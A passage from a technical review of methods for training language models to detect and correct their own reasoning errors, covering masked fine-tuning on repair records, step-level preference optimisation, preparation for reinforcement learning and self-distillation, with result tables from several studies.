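*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to criticise and revise their answers, gives the usual formula for SFT with a loss mask:

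*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the problem, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *m*ₜ is 1 for a trained token and 0 for a masked one. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce *L*. A masked token adds nothing to the sum, but it stays in the context the model uses to predict every later token.

In the repair record for the pen problem, the mask covers the step that ends in 111 pens. The model then learns to notice the error mostly from the first token of the flag. If the model gives that token a 1% chance after the wrong step, the token adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. At 90%, the token adds only 0.1. The rest of the flag and the diagnosis come after the flag has begun, so they teach the model how to explain an error but not how to notice one. The corrected step teaches it to replace 111 with 81, and the last step teaches it to continue from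 the new value.

Correct steps also train error recognition, because the model has to learn when not to flag a step. When one correct step follows another, training raises the probability of the new step's first word and so lowers the probability of a flag in that position. Ordinary solutions contain many such examples.

Wu and colleagues varied the loss weight on the flag and the corrected step in their planted arithmetic and Sudoku errors, but neither recognition nor correction improved significantly. A builder might consider giving the flag extra weight because it makes up only a few tokens of a record.

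Researchers who train agents also mask errors, so that the model doesn't learn to make them. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), on agents that work with remote-sensing images, masks the wrong actions but keeps the environment's feedback and the recovery that follows. This improved both Qwen3 models tested, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automatically finds and masks the steps that led to tool failures or failing tests in 18,000 runs by a coding agent. Together with a curriculum that starts with easier tasks, this added 3.8 points to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The rule may mask some useful actions, since running a test that fails is often the right way to reproduce a bug.

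### Mixing repair records with ordinary solutions

Yan and colleagues combine their 532,000 repair records with the 395,000 original solutions, so 57% of the records contain an error. They include the original solutions to preserve what the model would have learned without corrections. They train on the mixture for three epochs.

Extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Yan and colleagues' control, which has the same number of records (927,000) but repeats ordinary solutions, gained almost nothing on MATH. They didn't test another ratio or a version without the mask, so their results support the recipe as a whole rather than either choice on its own.

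With six steps per solution and one error per repair record, this mixture has about one wrong step for every ten correct ones. The trained model will probably make fewer errors than that. If it makes only one for every 50 correct steps, errors are five times as common in the training data as in the model's own solutions, so the model would tend to flag too many doubtful steps. Adding ordinary solutions reduces this bias, but it also makes corrections a smaller part of the training.

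Some training sets contain far fewer repairs. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model correct an agent's wrong actions as they happened. They mixed 708 of these corrected runs with about 2,800 successful expert runs, a ratio of one to four. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model did better after training on this mixture than on all of the roughly 5,600 expert runs. To limit forgetting, they trained the final model from the original LLaMA-2 weights rather than from the agent that had made the errors.

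*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) varies the share of masked correction records in the training data from 10% to 90%. The researchers pushed Llama-3.1-8B off topic by altering its internal activations as it wrote. Training on more correction data made the model start again more often, but the new attempts were no more likely to be an improvement. Total recoveries rose only because the model tried more often. Drifting off topic is very different from making a wrong calculation, so the result is only a warning that a higher share of correction data may change how often a model corrects itself without making the corrections better.

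### A controlled experiment on artificial problems

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful evidence on error rates, masking and timing, but all of it comes from artificial problems, which a program writes along with their full solutions. Each problem describes how some quantities depend on others, such as the number of backpacks in a school's film studios, and asks for one of them. All arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the numbers small, so the model's main mistake is starting to calculate a quantity before it has the values it needs.

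To create the training errors, the program inserts the opening of a wrong step before each correct one with probability *r*, followed by a special marker called BACK. The wrong opening names a quantity that the solver can't calculate yet, and BACK retracts it before any calculation, without explaining what was wrong. The program may insert several wrong openings in a row, so the average number per correct step is *r*/(1 − *r*), which is 0.25 at *r* = 0.2 and 1 at *r* = 0.5.

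Ye and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 small, about 124 million parameters, from scratch on these problems alone. They trained every model in a comparison on the same number of tokens, which works out to about 39 billion for the easier of the two problem families. Errors make solutions longer, so a model given data with more errors was trained on fewer problems. In the easier family, the training problems needed at most 15 operations and the hardest test problems needed 23. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

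The table gives accuracy on one of the hardest test sets, with 23 operations and the question placed before the facts, and average accuracy over all test sets. Each score is the best across two training runs and two ways of generating the answer.

| Error rate *r* | Hard set, no mask | Hard set, masked | All sets, no mask | All sets, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3% | – | 91.8% | – |
| 0.05 | 78.8% | 82.3% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
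| 0.1 | 81.7% | 84.0% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 90.9% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 93.2% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

More errors in training led to better results, even though the model saw fewer problems. Accuracy on the hard set rose from 78% to 94% at an error rate of 0.5. Masking made almost no difference on average. It helped on this hard set at the lower error rates, but on a similar set with the question at the end, it lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 87.8% at an error rate of 0.2.

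The models rarely copied the errors. At an error rate of 0.2, a 12-step training solution contains about three withdrawn openings, but the trained model used the marker fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even without a mask. This is because each new step in the training data is still correct 80% of the time, and the model favours the most likely options when it generates text.

The most likely opening can still be correct at an error rate of 0.5. Suppose, as in an example from Ye and colleagues, that two quantities are ready to calculate and eight are not. Each correct opening then has a 25% chance and each wrong one about 6%. In practice, however, the models trained at this rate withdrew two to four openings per problem, and masking reduced that number.

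This explanation depends on the errors being spread over many options, which may not be true of a student's own errors. If most records with the puppy prefix continue with the same 730 cups, a model trained without masking will learn to write that step by default. The artificial errors are also only a few words long and contain no false calculation. Masking the wrong step in ordinary repair records therefore still seems wise.

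### Why timing matters

Ye and colleagues also took models trained only on correct solutions and tried to teach them to correct errors afterwards. Error detection was easy to add. They froze the model, attached a small classifier, and trained the classifier and a slight adjustment to the model's input layer to predict whether the model could calculate a quantity it had just named. The classifier was right 99% of the time.

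Ye and colleagues then ran the classifier while the model was solving problems. Whenever the classifier detected a mistake, their software deleted the sentence and had the model try again, up to ten times per solution. On one hard set, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, while a model trained on corrections from the start reached 95%. They conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from detecting it and trying again.

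However, the classifier was much worse at detecting the model's own mistakes than the 99% suggests, because that figure covers all the quantities it might have to judge. When the model made mistakes, the classifier had only about a 60% chance of recognising the first one. Replacing the classifier with a perfect detector, which is possible when a program has the right answer, improved accuracy far more. So the method failed at least partly because the classifier often missed the model's own mistakes.

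Ye and colleagues next compared full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with several ranks of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two narrow matrices to some of the weight matrices. The rank is the width of those narrow matrices. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, rank 8 means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2%. All the correction data had an error rate of 0.2.

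| Training | All sets, no mask | All sets, masked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 91.8% | – |
| Then corrections, LoRA rank 4 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Then corrections, LoRA rank 32 | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| Then corrections, LoRA rank 256 | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Then corrections, full fine-tuning | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Corrections from the start | 96.2% | 96.3% |

LoRA produced at most a small gain, and at low ranks it made the model worse. Masking made a difference of more than five points at rank 4. The finding that masks are unnecessary therefore applies to training from scratch and to full fine-tuning on a very large amount of data, but not to LoRA.

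Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as many tokens as the original training. Training on correction data from the start, with the same doubled total of tokens, gave similar results. Ye and colleagues therefore advise developers to put corrections in pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, rather than leave them for fine-tuning.

Few builders can follow that advice, because most start from a model that someone else has pretrained. Such a model is still a better starting point than one that has seen only perfect solutions, since ordinary pretraining text contains at least some corrections. Yan and colleagues don't mention LoRA, and their learning rate is typical of full fine-tuning. Their three passes cover about 2.8 million records, which is tiny compared with pretraining, but the training still improved accuracy a little.

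### A cheap substitute for real errors

The program that writes these problems can identify exactly which steps are wrong, but a builder with ordinary solutions cannot. Ye and colleagues therefore tested a substitute that needs no checking. They took a correct solution, inserted the opening of a random later step too early, and withdrew it with the marker. In the pen problem, a builder could put "81 ÷ 9" straight after the first step, withdraw it, and continue with "96 − 15 = 81".

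At an error rate of 0.1, this substitute gave an average accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 94.9% for genuine errors. At 0.2, it gave 95.1%, compared with 96.2%. But at 0.5 it fell to 74.6%, far below the 91.8% of a model trained on correct solutions alone. The later step is sometimes a valid next step, so this data can teach a model to withdraw correct work, which probably explains the drop. The method also teaches a model only not to skip steps, and gives it no practice with misread questions or wrong arithmetic.

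*RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) tried the same substitute on a practical task, turning English questions into database queries. The researchers took 9,135 questions from BIRD, a public benchmark, and had GPT-4o write reasoning steps for each query. They then inserted random later steps, each followed by the marker, and trained all the weights of OpenCoder, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model.

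The model trained on error-free reasoning wrote queries that returned the right result 54.7% of the time. With errors inserted at rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the scores were 56.5%, 58.7%, 58.7%, 56.8% and 57.6%. The largest gain, four points, is encouraging because the questions are real and the model had already been through ordinary pretraining. The scores also suggest using a lower error rate than the one that worked best with genuine errors on the artificial problems.

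It is less clear that the gain comes from correction. Raczkowska and colleagues point out that the model was less confident in the tokens just before the marker than in those just after it, and take this as evidence that it notices its mistakes. But the inserted steps in the training data were random, so a model that merely imitated them would also be unsure which one to write, and then more confident about the correct step.

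They also report that LoRA fails. On the data with an error rate of 0.3, LoRA scored 11.7% at rank 8 and never more than 50.1%, compared with 58.7% for full training. However, they did not try LoRA on the error-free data. It might have done just as badly there, in which case the problem would be LoRA's limited capacity for the whole task rather than for correction.

### Tests on ordinary mathematical text

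In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested corrections on mathematical reasoning in ordinary language. They started with self-distillation, in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also sees a worked solution, and replaced 25%, 50% or all of the updates with SFT on corrections. To make each correction, GPT-5.6 Sol marked an error in a failed attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it, and the frozen copy then wrote the new continuation.

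The more Qiu and Agarwal trained the student on corrections, the better it predicted corrections to problems it had not seen. But when continuing from an unseen prefix containing an error, all three versions reached the right answer less often than the version trained by self-distillation alone. Training only on corrections also lowered the average score on five competition sets, by 7.25 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.42 points for Qwen3-8B, compared with the untrained models. Qiu and Agarwal ran a control with the same prefixes on the 4B model and attribute its decline to the correction text itself.

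This small pilot tested the two models on only 25 and 20 held-out questions, and they already solved 86% to 92% of them before training, which left little room for improvement. Like the activation-steering experiment, Qiu and Agarwal's standard setup trains only LoRA weights. Both results fit Ye and colleagues' finding that LoRA can't add effective correction. But neither study trained all the weights on the same correction records, so other causes remain possible.

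*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives a more favourable result for late training. It measures a "blind spot", the tendency of models to leave an error in their own answer that they would correct in a user's message. After two passes of fine-tuning on text containing errors and corrections, this blind spot shrank by 76%. Corrections from outside mathematics also helped with mathematical errors. This suggests that many models already know how to correct a mistake and need to learn when to do it, which is much easier to add by fine-tuning. However, the benchmark supplies the errors, so the result doesn't show that a model will catch its own.

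### How much of a replacement record to train on

A replacement record has no wrong step to mask, so the main choice is how much of the text around the correction to include. Yang and colleagues compared four versions on 235 competition-style problems, using SFT alone. They measured how many problems the fine-tuned model solved at least once and what share of all its attempts succeeded.

| Version | Problems solved | Successful attempts |
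|---|---|---|
| Prefix and correction, filtered | 202 | 7.71% |
| Same, without the filter | 196 | 5.06% |
| Same as the first, but not trained on the prefix | 162 | 2.87% |
| Same as the first, with the continuation added | 111 | 2.31% |

The filter drops corrections that never led to the right answer. Without it, the model solved only six fewer problems, but the share of successful attempts fell by a third. A builder who can't run the filter would still keep most of the benefit in problems solved.

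Training on the prefix made a bigger difference. Yang and colleagues reason that a correction is useful only if the model reaches the point where it applies. If training changes the model without reinforcing the prefix, the model may start the same problem differently and make a different error that the correction doesn't address. Collecting corrections for every possible prefix would be impractical.

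Training on the prefix may also help keep the model close to its original behaviour. The model wrote the prefix itself, and training on random samples of a model's own writing has, on average, no effect on its weights at first. Once other training starts to change the model, those samples pull it back. The prefixes aren't a random sample, since they all come from failed attempts, but they may still have a similar effect. Without the prefixes in the loss, the entire loss falls on a short correction that the model would seldom have written unaided, so the same number of updates could change the model more than intended.

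Adding the continuation did the most harm. Yang and colleagues argue that training on one complete solution makes the model explore fewer alternatives. This matters because they use SFT to prepare the model for RL, which benefits from variety, as does their count of problems solved over many attempts. But loss of variety is probably not the whole explanation, because the share of successful attempts also fell, from 7.71% to 2.31%. Repetition alone could have left that share unchanged or even raised it.

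The result shouldn't be applied directly to repair records. Yan and colleagues trained on the rest of the solution after each correction, and accuracy improved. Their continuations are a few lines of reference text in the same style as the ordinary solutions in the mixture, whereas Yang and colleagues' continuations can run to thousands of tokens and may contain unsound steps. A repair record also needs at least some text after the correction, to show the model using the new value.

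The paper's printed training objective includes every step up to and including the first error, so implementing it literally would train the model on the incorrect step. The paper's description and algorithm both end the prefix just before that step.

Yang and colleagues also compared their roughly 1,000 records with other training text, including reference solutions, solutions the model rewrote in full after seeing a reference, and reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. Their records were the most probable under the original model, and the model trained on them solved the most problems, both in training and on new tests. Models trained on the other kinds of text ranked roughly in order of how probable that text was. Training on the less probable text also made the model's next-token predictions more random.

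Yang and colleagues note that this relationship may not be causal. The kinds of text differ in other ways, such as length and how much of the solution they reveal. Still, the average probability that the student assigns to a record's tokens is easy to check before training, because it takes only one forward pass per record. Records with unusually low averages are good candidates for rewriting in the student's own style.

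## Using the data for preference training and before reinforcement learning

SFT raises the probability of the text in a record but doesn't directly make a particular mistake less likely. Lai and colleagues cite evidence that SFT makes wrong outputs more likely along with correct ones. Preference training makes correct outputs more likely relative to wrong ones. Branch points suit it well because each supplies two continuations of the same prefix, one of which is known to be worse.

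### Preferring the correct next step

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the usual method for training on preference pairs. It normally compares two complete answers. Step-DPO, the method of Lai and colleagues, compares two versions of a single step. The loss for one pair is:

*L* = −log σ(*β* log [*P*(*s*⁺ | *x*, *h*) / *P*₀(*s*⁺ | *x*, *h*)] − *β* log [*P*(*s*⁻ | *x*, *h*) / *P*₀(*s*⁻ | *x*, *h*)])

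Here *x* is the problem, *h* is the correct steps so far, *s*⁺ is the correct next step and *s*⁻ is the wrong one. *P* is the probability under the model in training, and *P*₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of it made before training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The setting *β*, which was 0.4 or 0.5 in these experiments, controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy.

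In the pen problem, *s*⁺ is "96 − 15 = 81" and *s*⁻ is "96 + 15 = 111". Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the subtraction and halves that of the addition, the loss at *β* = 0.4 falls to 0.45.

Lai and colleagues compare single steps because most wrong solutions begin correctly. If the rejected text is a whole solution, training also lowers the probability of its correct opening. In Step-DPO, the opening is part of the context for both the preferred and rejected steps, so the loss doesn't penalise it. With 5,000 pairs, ordinary DPO raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 61.7% to 62.5% on MATH, and Step-DPO raised it to 64.1%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the scores were 54.8% before training, 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO.

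To get the correct step, Lai and colleagues resample from the prefix until a continuation reaches the right answer, then keep only its first step. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.8% when trained on its own correct steps and 55.1% when trained on steps that GPT-4 had corrected. They explain that GPT-4's steps have a low probability under the model, and that training has difficulty raising this probability. The gap is about 35 of the 5,000 test problems, so it's weak evidence by itself.

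With the full set of 10,000 pairs, six models already trained with SFT gained 1.0 to 3.0 points on MATH, and the largest models gained the most. A DeepSeekMath model already trained with RL gained 1.5 points.

One weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the gap between the two steps. Suppose training halves the probability of the subtraction and cuts that of the addition to an eighth of its previous value. The loss is again 0.45, as if the subtraction's probability had doubled and the addition's had halved, but the model has become less likely to write the correct step. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that DPO tends to lower the probability of the rejected text faster than it raises that of the preferred text. A builder should therefore track the probability of the correct steps during training, as well as the gap.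 The survey also criticizes DPO for learning only from the pairs it is given, so that it can't discover better solutions by sampling new ones.

In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues criticize Step-DPO for ignoring every step except the first wrong one and for needing people or GPT-4 to find it. Their alternative uses rewards for all the steps in a solution, which avoids having to locate the error but makes training depend on the accuracy of those rewards.

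*GPO* (2025) connects single-step preference training with RL. It proves that, under certain conditions, the best model for the DPO loss is also the best model for an objective that weights each sampled step by exp(*A*/*β*). *A* is the step's *advantage*, which is how much better the expected result is after this step than on average from the same prefix. Suppose the student in the pen problem succeeds 75% of the time after the first step. The subtraction, with 15 successes in 16, then has an advantage of about +0.19, and the addition has an advantage of −0.75. At *β* = 0.4, their weights are 1.6 and 0.15, so the subtraction counts about ten times as much.

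The theorem requires both steps to come from the frozen model and the preference between them to follow the advantage. The first condition roughly holds when builders sample pairs from their own student, but not when they reuse another model's pairs. The second can fail when the student doesn't succeed after a correct step. The bagging step, for example, is correct but led to no successes, so its advantage is as low as the addition's.

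### Preferring a repair

A Step-DPO pair trains the model to avoid a mistake. Self-Fix Step-DPO, the method in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, moves the branch one step later, so that the wrong step becomes part of the prefix:

*L* = −log σ(*β* log [*P*(*c*⁺ | *x*, *h*, *s*⁻) / *P*₀(*c*⁺ | *x*, *h*, *s*⁻)] − *β* log [*P*(*n*⁻ | *x*, *h*, *s*⁻) / *P*₀(*n*⁻ | *x*, *h*, *s*⁻)])

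The preferred text *c*⁺ is a flag followed by the corrected step, and the rejected text *n*⁻ is the step that carries the error forward, as in the preference pair for the pen problem. No loss mask is needed because the wrong step appears only in the context.

The first training stage is ordinary Step-DPO on the 10,000 pairs from Lai and colleagues. The second uses 8,416 repair pairs that the researchers made from the same data by adding one of 16 stock phrases to each corrected step. In a variant, GPT-4o also writes an explanation of the error between the phrase and the correction.

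The researchers tested seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average gain in percentage points over the untrained models. GaoKao 2023 has 385 questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, and OCW has 272 undergraduate science problems.

| Benchmark | Step-DPO alone | Both stages | Both stages, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| GSM8K | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
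| GaoKao 2023 | 2.99 | 3.80 | 4.03 |
| OCW | 1.26 | 3.79 | 4.23 |

Most of the gain on MATH comes from the first stage. The repair pairs add only 0.2 points, or about 10 of the 5,000 problems. Their clearest effect is on OCW, where they add 2.5 points. That is only about seven problems, and two of the seven models account for three quarters of that gain. The second stage also adds four more passes of training, so some of the difference may come from the extra training rather than from repair.

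Skipping the first stage did more harm. Qwen2-7B scored 53.9% on MATH before training, 55.6% after both stages, and 53.1% when trained only on the repair pairs. The instruction-following version scored 55.7%, 58.6%, and 53.1%, respectively. The paper gives the gap between the last two scores as 4.1 points, but they differ by 5.5. Either gap would put the model below its score before training. Mixing the two kinds of pairs in a single stage was also worse than training on them in order.

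The researchers' explanation is that a model with weak step-by-step reasoning can't learn to judge steps and correct them at the same time. The makeup of the repair pairs may also contribute. Every prefix in them ends in an error and every preferred continuation starts with a flag, so a model could reduce the loss by flagging more often. Adding some pairs with a correct prefix, where the preferred text continues the solution and the rejected text flags an error that isn't there, would discourage this. The first stage already helps somewhat, because it rewards correct steps that continue without interruption.

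### Giving RL something to reward

Training on preference pairs or SFT records can be the last stage, or it can prepare a model for outcome-reward RL. In that kind of RL, the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group fails.

A small improvement before reinforcement learning can greatly increase the share of groups that include a correct solution. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of eight-attempt groups include one. If SFT raises the success rate to 1%, that share rises to 7.7%, and at 5% it is 34%.

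Yang and colleagues checked for this improvement before starting RL. They drew 32 problems from their training set and 32 from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and counted how many the model solved at least once in *k* attempts. After SFT on replacement records, the model solved more problems than the original model in both sets at every *k* from 16 to 1,024. It also assigned a higher probability to corrected steps for test problems it was not trained on, which suggests that it learned more than the particular corrections in its records.

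They then trained each differently prepared version of their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 400 steps of RL. The published average covers five columns of results, including the reward on the training problems. The table also gives the average without that column.

| Training | Four test sets | Training problems | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 5.5 | 21.2 |
| RL alone | 32.0 | 13.5 | 28.3 |
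| RL with hints from reference solutions | 29.9 | 23.1 | 28.6 |
| SFT on reference solutions, then RL | 21.2 | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| SFT on the model's rewritten solutions, then RL | 28.7 | 23.2 | 27.6 |
| SFT on replacement records, then RL | 34.9 | 28.8 | 33.7 |

Replacement records add 5.5 points to RL alone on the published average, but only 3.0 on the test sets, because the average includes the training problems, where the improvement is largest. All four methods that use reference solutions unsurprisingly beat RL alone on the training problems, but only replacement records also beat it on the test sets. This is the experiment's best evidence for them, since it suggests that the other methods taught the model more about particular problems than about how to solve new ones.

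The size of the advantage is uncertain. Yang and colleagues hand-picked the 40 test problems from IMO-AnswerBench, choosing ten with easily checked answers from each of four areas. The benchmark's other 360 problems went into the pool from which they selected training problems. The trained model succeeded in 25.6% of its attempts on the 40 problems, compared with 23.5% for RL alone and 11.7% for the original model. Most of the nearly 14-point gain is therefore due to RL. The records account for 2.2 points, less than the 2.5 points that one problem is worth. Each problem's score is fairly precise because it is based on 128 attempts, but 40 problems is still a small sample. The gains on the other test sets were 3.3 points on a November 2025 Harvard–MIT competition, 1.0 on AMO-Bench and 5.5 on Apex Shortlist. The last two scores count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

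### Why reference solutions made RL worse

Fine-tuning on reference solutions before RL left the model worse on the test sets than no training. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the solutions being unlikely under the original model. Learning them requires moving probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, which raises the *entropy* of the model's predictions, meaning that probability is spread more evenly over many tokens. For example, if the split between two tokens goes from 90:10 to 50:50, the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69.

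High entropy matters more in long solutions. If each token has a 0.01% chance of derailing an attempt, about 50% of attempts survive 7,000 tokens. If that chance doubles to 0.02%, only about 25% survive. RL then starts with attempts that are more random and succeed less often. Longer fine-tuning can make the model confident again, but Yang and colleagues argue that it also distorts the reasoning habits the model already had.

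A replacement record disturbs the model much less, because nearly all of the record is the student's own attempt. After SFT on these records, the model's entropy stayed close to its original value.

However, likelihood can't be the whole explanation. Adding the student's own continuations to the records also did harm, although that text should have been about as probable as the rest. Training on complete solutions therefore seems harmful in itself. The reference solutions and rewritten solutions in the RL comparison were also complete, so both causes could have contributed. Training on complete reference solutions to which the student assigns high probability would help separate them.

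### Starting RL from whole attempts

A builder can also prepare a model for RL without finding the first wrong step. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) samples five attempts from the student at each problem in the MATH training set and joins them into examples of one to four attempts. A check follows each attempt, and only the last attempt is correct. Examples for problems that the student often fails contain more attempts. The loss mask covers the failed attempts, so the model trains only on the checks and the final solution.

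When asked to verify an answer, models tended to solve the problem again and compare the results, which can repeat the same mistake. Ma and colleagues instead asked for a check that doesn't re-solve the problem. For instance, if the answer to "27 increased by twice a number is 39" is 6, the check is to double 6 and add 27, which gives 39.

They then tried two kinds of RL. In the outcome version, the whole response gets +1 if its last answer is right and −1 if it's wrong. In the process version, each attempt and each check gets +1 or −1, and training compares it with others that followed the same history of successes and failures. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH.

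| Model | Starting examples | Before training | After SFT | After process RL | After outcome RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3,111 | 51.0% | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 4,366 | 51.2% | 61.2% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,614 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 53.6% | 55.0% |

Self-correction probably explains little of the first model's 30.6-point jump. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that hasn't learned to follow instructions, and Qwen's instruction-following version scores 83.2%. SFT on a similar number of long solutions by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, took the base model to 80.2%. Many kinds of worked examples seem able to bring out ability that this model already has. For the Llama model, which had already learned to follow instructions, SFT added only 1.6 points and outcome RL another 5.4. The main comparison has no version that skipped SFT, so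 it doesn't show how much of the later gain depended on the starting examples.

RL made the corrections more useful. After SFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B corrected 6.5% of its wrong first answers and changed 2.0% of its right ones to wrong. After outcome RL, those rates were 13.6% and 1.0%. If a fifth of first answers are wrong, self-correction lowers overall accuracy by about 0.3 points after SFT and raises it by about 1.9 points after RL. This fits the plan of Ma and colleagues, who expected SFT only to introduce the behaviour. They took that expectation from Kumar and colleagues, who developed the RL method SCoRe.

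*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design, called SPOC. Some of its examples contain a wrong attempt, a check that rejects it and a correct attempt. Others contain a correct attempt and a check that accepts it. The base model writes every part, but it is given a correct attempt when it writes the checks. The loss mask again covers the wrong attempts.

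Zhao and colleagues found that giving the two kinds of example roughly equal weight made the checks more accurate and the later RL more stable. This supports including records in which the model checks correct work and moves on. However, a balance that suits whole attempts may be wrong for single steps, since most steps in a solution are correct.

During RL, they reward each attempt for a right answer and each check for a right verdict, which stops the model from earning full reward by approving or rejecting everything. Together, the two stages raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH500 by 8.8 points and the 70-billion-parameter version's by 11.6. On AIME 2024, the gains were 3.3 and 6.7 points, or one and two problems.

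These methods need only a checker for final answers, so they avoid most of the work of locating errors and writing corrections. However, the model learns to revise finished attempts rather than repair an error mid-solution.

### Learning from failed attempts without writing corrections

In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (October 2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues go further and leave out both the correction records and the reward-based updates. They started from the observation that independent attempts waste effort by repeating mistakes. On MATH-500, 47% of the wrong answers they sampled repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem.

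Their method, LEAF, has two phases:

1. **Exploration.** The model attempts a problem, and a checker grades the answer. For the next attempt, the model sees the end of its last answer (up to 2,000 tokens), the verdict and any other feedback, such as a failed software test. Every fifth attempt starts afresh, so that one bad idea doesn't dominate. The model's weights stay fixed.
2. **Self-distillation.** The researchers collect the contexts that led to a right answer. A copy of the model that sees one of these contexts acts as the teacher. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer. At each token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

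Tests of the first phase allowed 24 graded attempts per problem on mathematics, programming and science. With LEAF, Qwen3-8B solved 80.8% of the problems at least once, compared with 77.4% with independent sampling. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct solved 84.5%, compared with 78.2%. LEAF needed about a quarter as many attempts to match the final result of independent sampling.

After both phases, which used separate training problems, the models answered new problems without seeing any earlier attempt. The table gives their average accuracy across the three subjects and their separate score on MATH-500.

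| Training | Qwen3-8B, overall | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Olmo-3-7B, overall | Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 84.1% | 59.9% | 89.1% |
| GRPO (standard outcome-reward RL) | 63.1% | 86.5% | 60.4% | 89.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.7% | 84.3% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
| SFT on rewritten solutions | 58.2% | 76.9% | 58.2% | 81.3% |
| LEAF | 64.7% | 91.9% | 63.0% | 90.6% |

The SFT version is the most relevant comparison for builders of correction data. The model rewrote successful answers from the same exploration as clean solutions that didn't mention earlier attempts. Training on these solutions lowered MATH-500 scores by more than seven points for both models, even though the researchers kept only correct ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewritten text reflects a context the student never sees, so imitating it pulls the student away from its own way of writing. LEAF avoids this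 problem by training on answers the student writes itself. The result is consistent with Yang and colleagues' warning about complete solutions, but the experiment didn't test short replacement or repair records.

Part of LEAF's advantage may come from longer answers. Models trained with LEAF gave answers 1.6 times as long as the original models' on average, compared with 1.14 times for GRPO and 0.93 times for SFT. Across the methods, accuracy tended to rise with length. Chen and colleagues had also switched off Qwen3-8B's extended reasoning mode, so LEAF may have taught the model to reason at length again. A comparison with equal limits on answer length would show how much of the gain remains.

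The method is also sensitive to the choice of measure for the difference between teacher and student. Chen and colleagues use the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. In a single run with another common measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, Qwen3-8B scored 59.7% overall, compared with 64.9% under the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. This was only slightly above its starting score.

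*Correcting or Continuing?* warned that a teacher that reads a flawed answer can also continue the flaw. LEAF may reduce this risk by choosing contexts that have already led to a right answer. With these contexts, the Qwen3-8B teacher solved 85.7% of the training problems, compared with 55.7% when its context came from a failed retry. But those figures come from the teacher's own answers. During training, it judges the student's text and could still accept a wrong step.

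LEAF is attractive when a builder has a reliable checker but no reference solutions and no good judge of individual steps. But it leaves no written corrections to inspect, and the accuracy figures don't show whether the model makes fewer errors or repairs more of them, so a builder who wants mid-solution repair would have to measure it separately.

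## Why models trained on such data may fail to correct their own errors

A model can learn to repair the errors in its training data and still miss most of its own errors. Wu and colleagues show this most clearly, using tasks simple enough for a program to check every step. Kumar and colleagues found a related failure in a larger model that revised whole answers.

### An experiment with planted errors

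Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether SFT could teach self-correction without the cost of RL. They took the idea from driving. A model that had learned only from correct recordings drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B) to multiply random four-digit numbers step by step and to solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles by always filling a cell that has only one possible number. Checking a multiplication step takes about as much work as doing it, but checking a Sudoku move is easier than finding one, so they added Sudoku to see whether easier checking would help.

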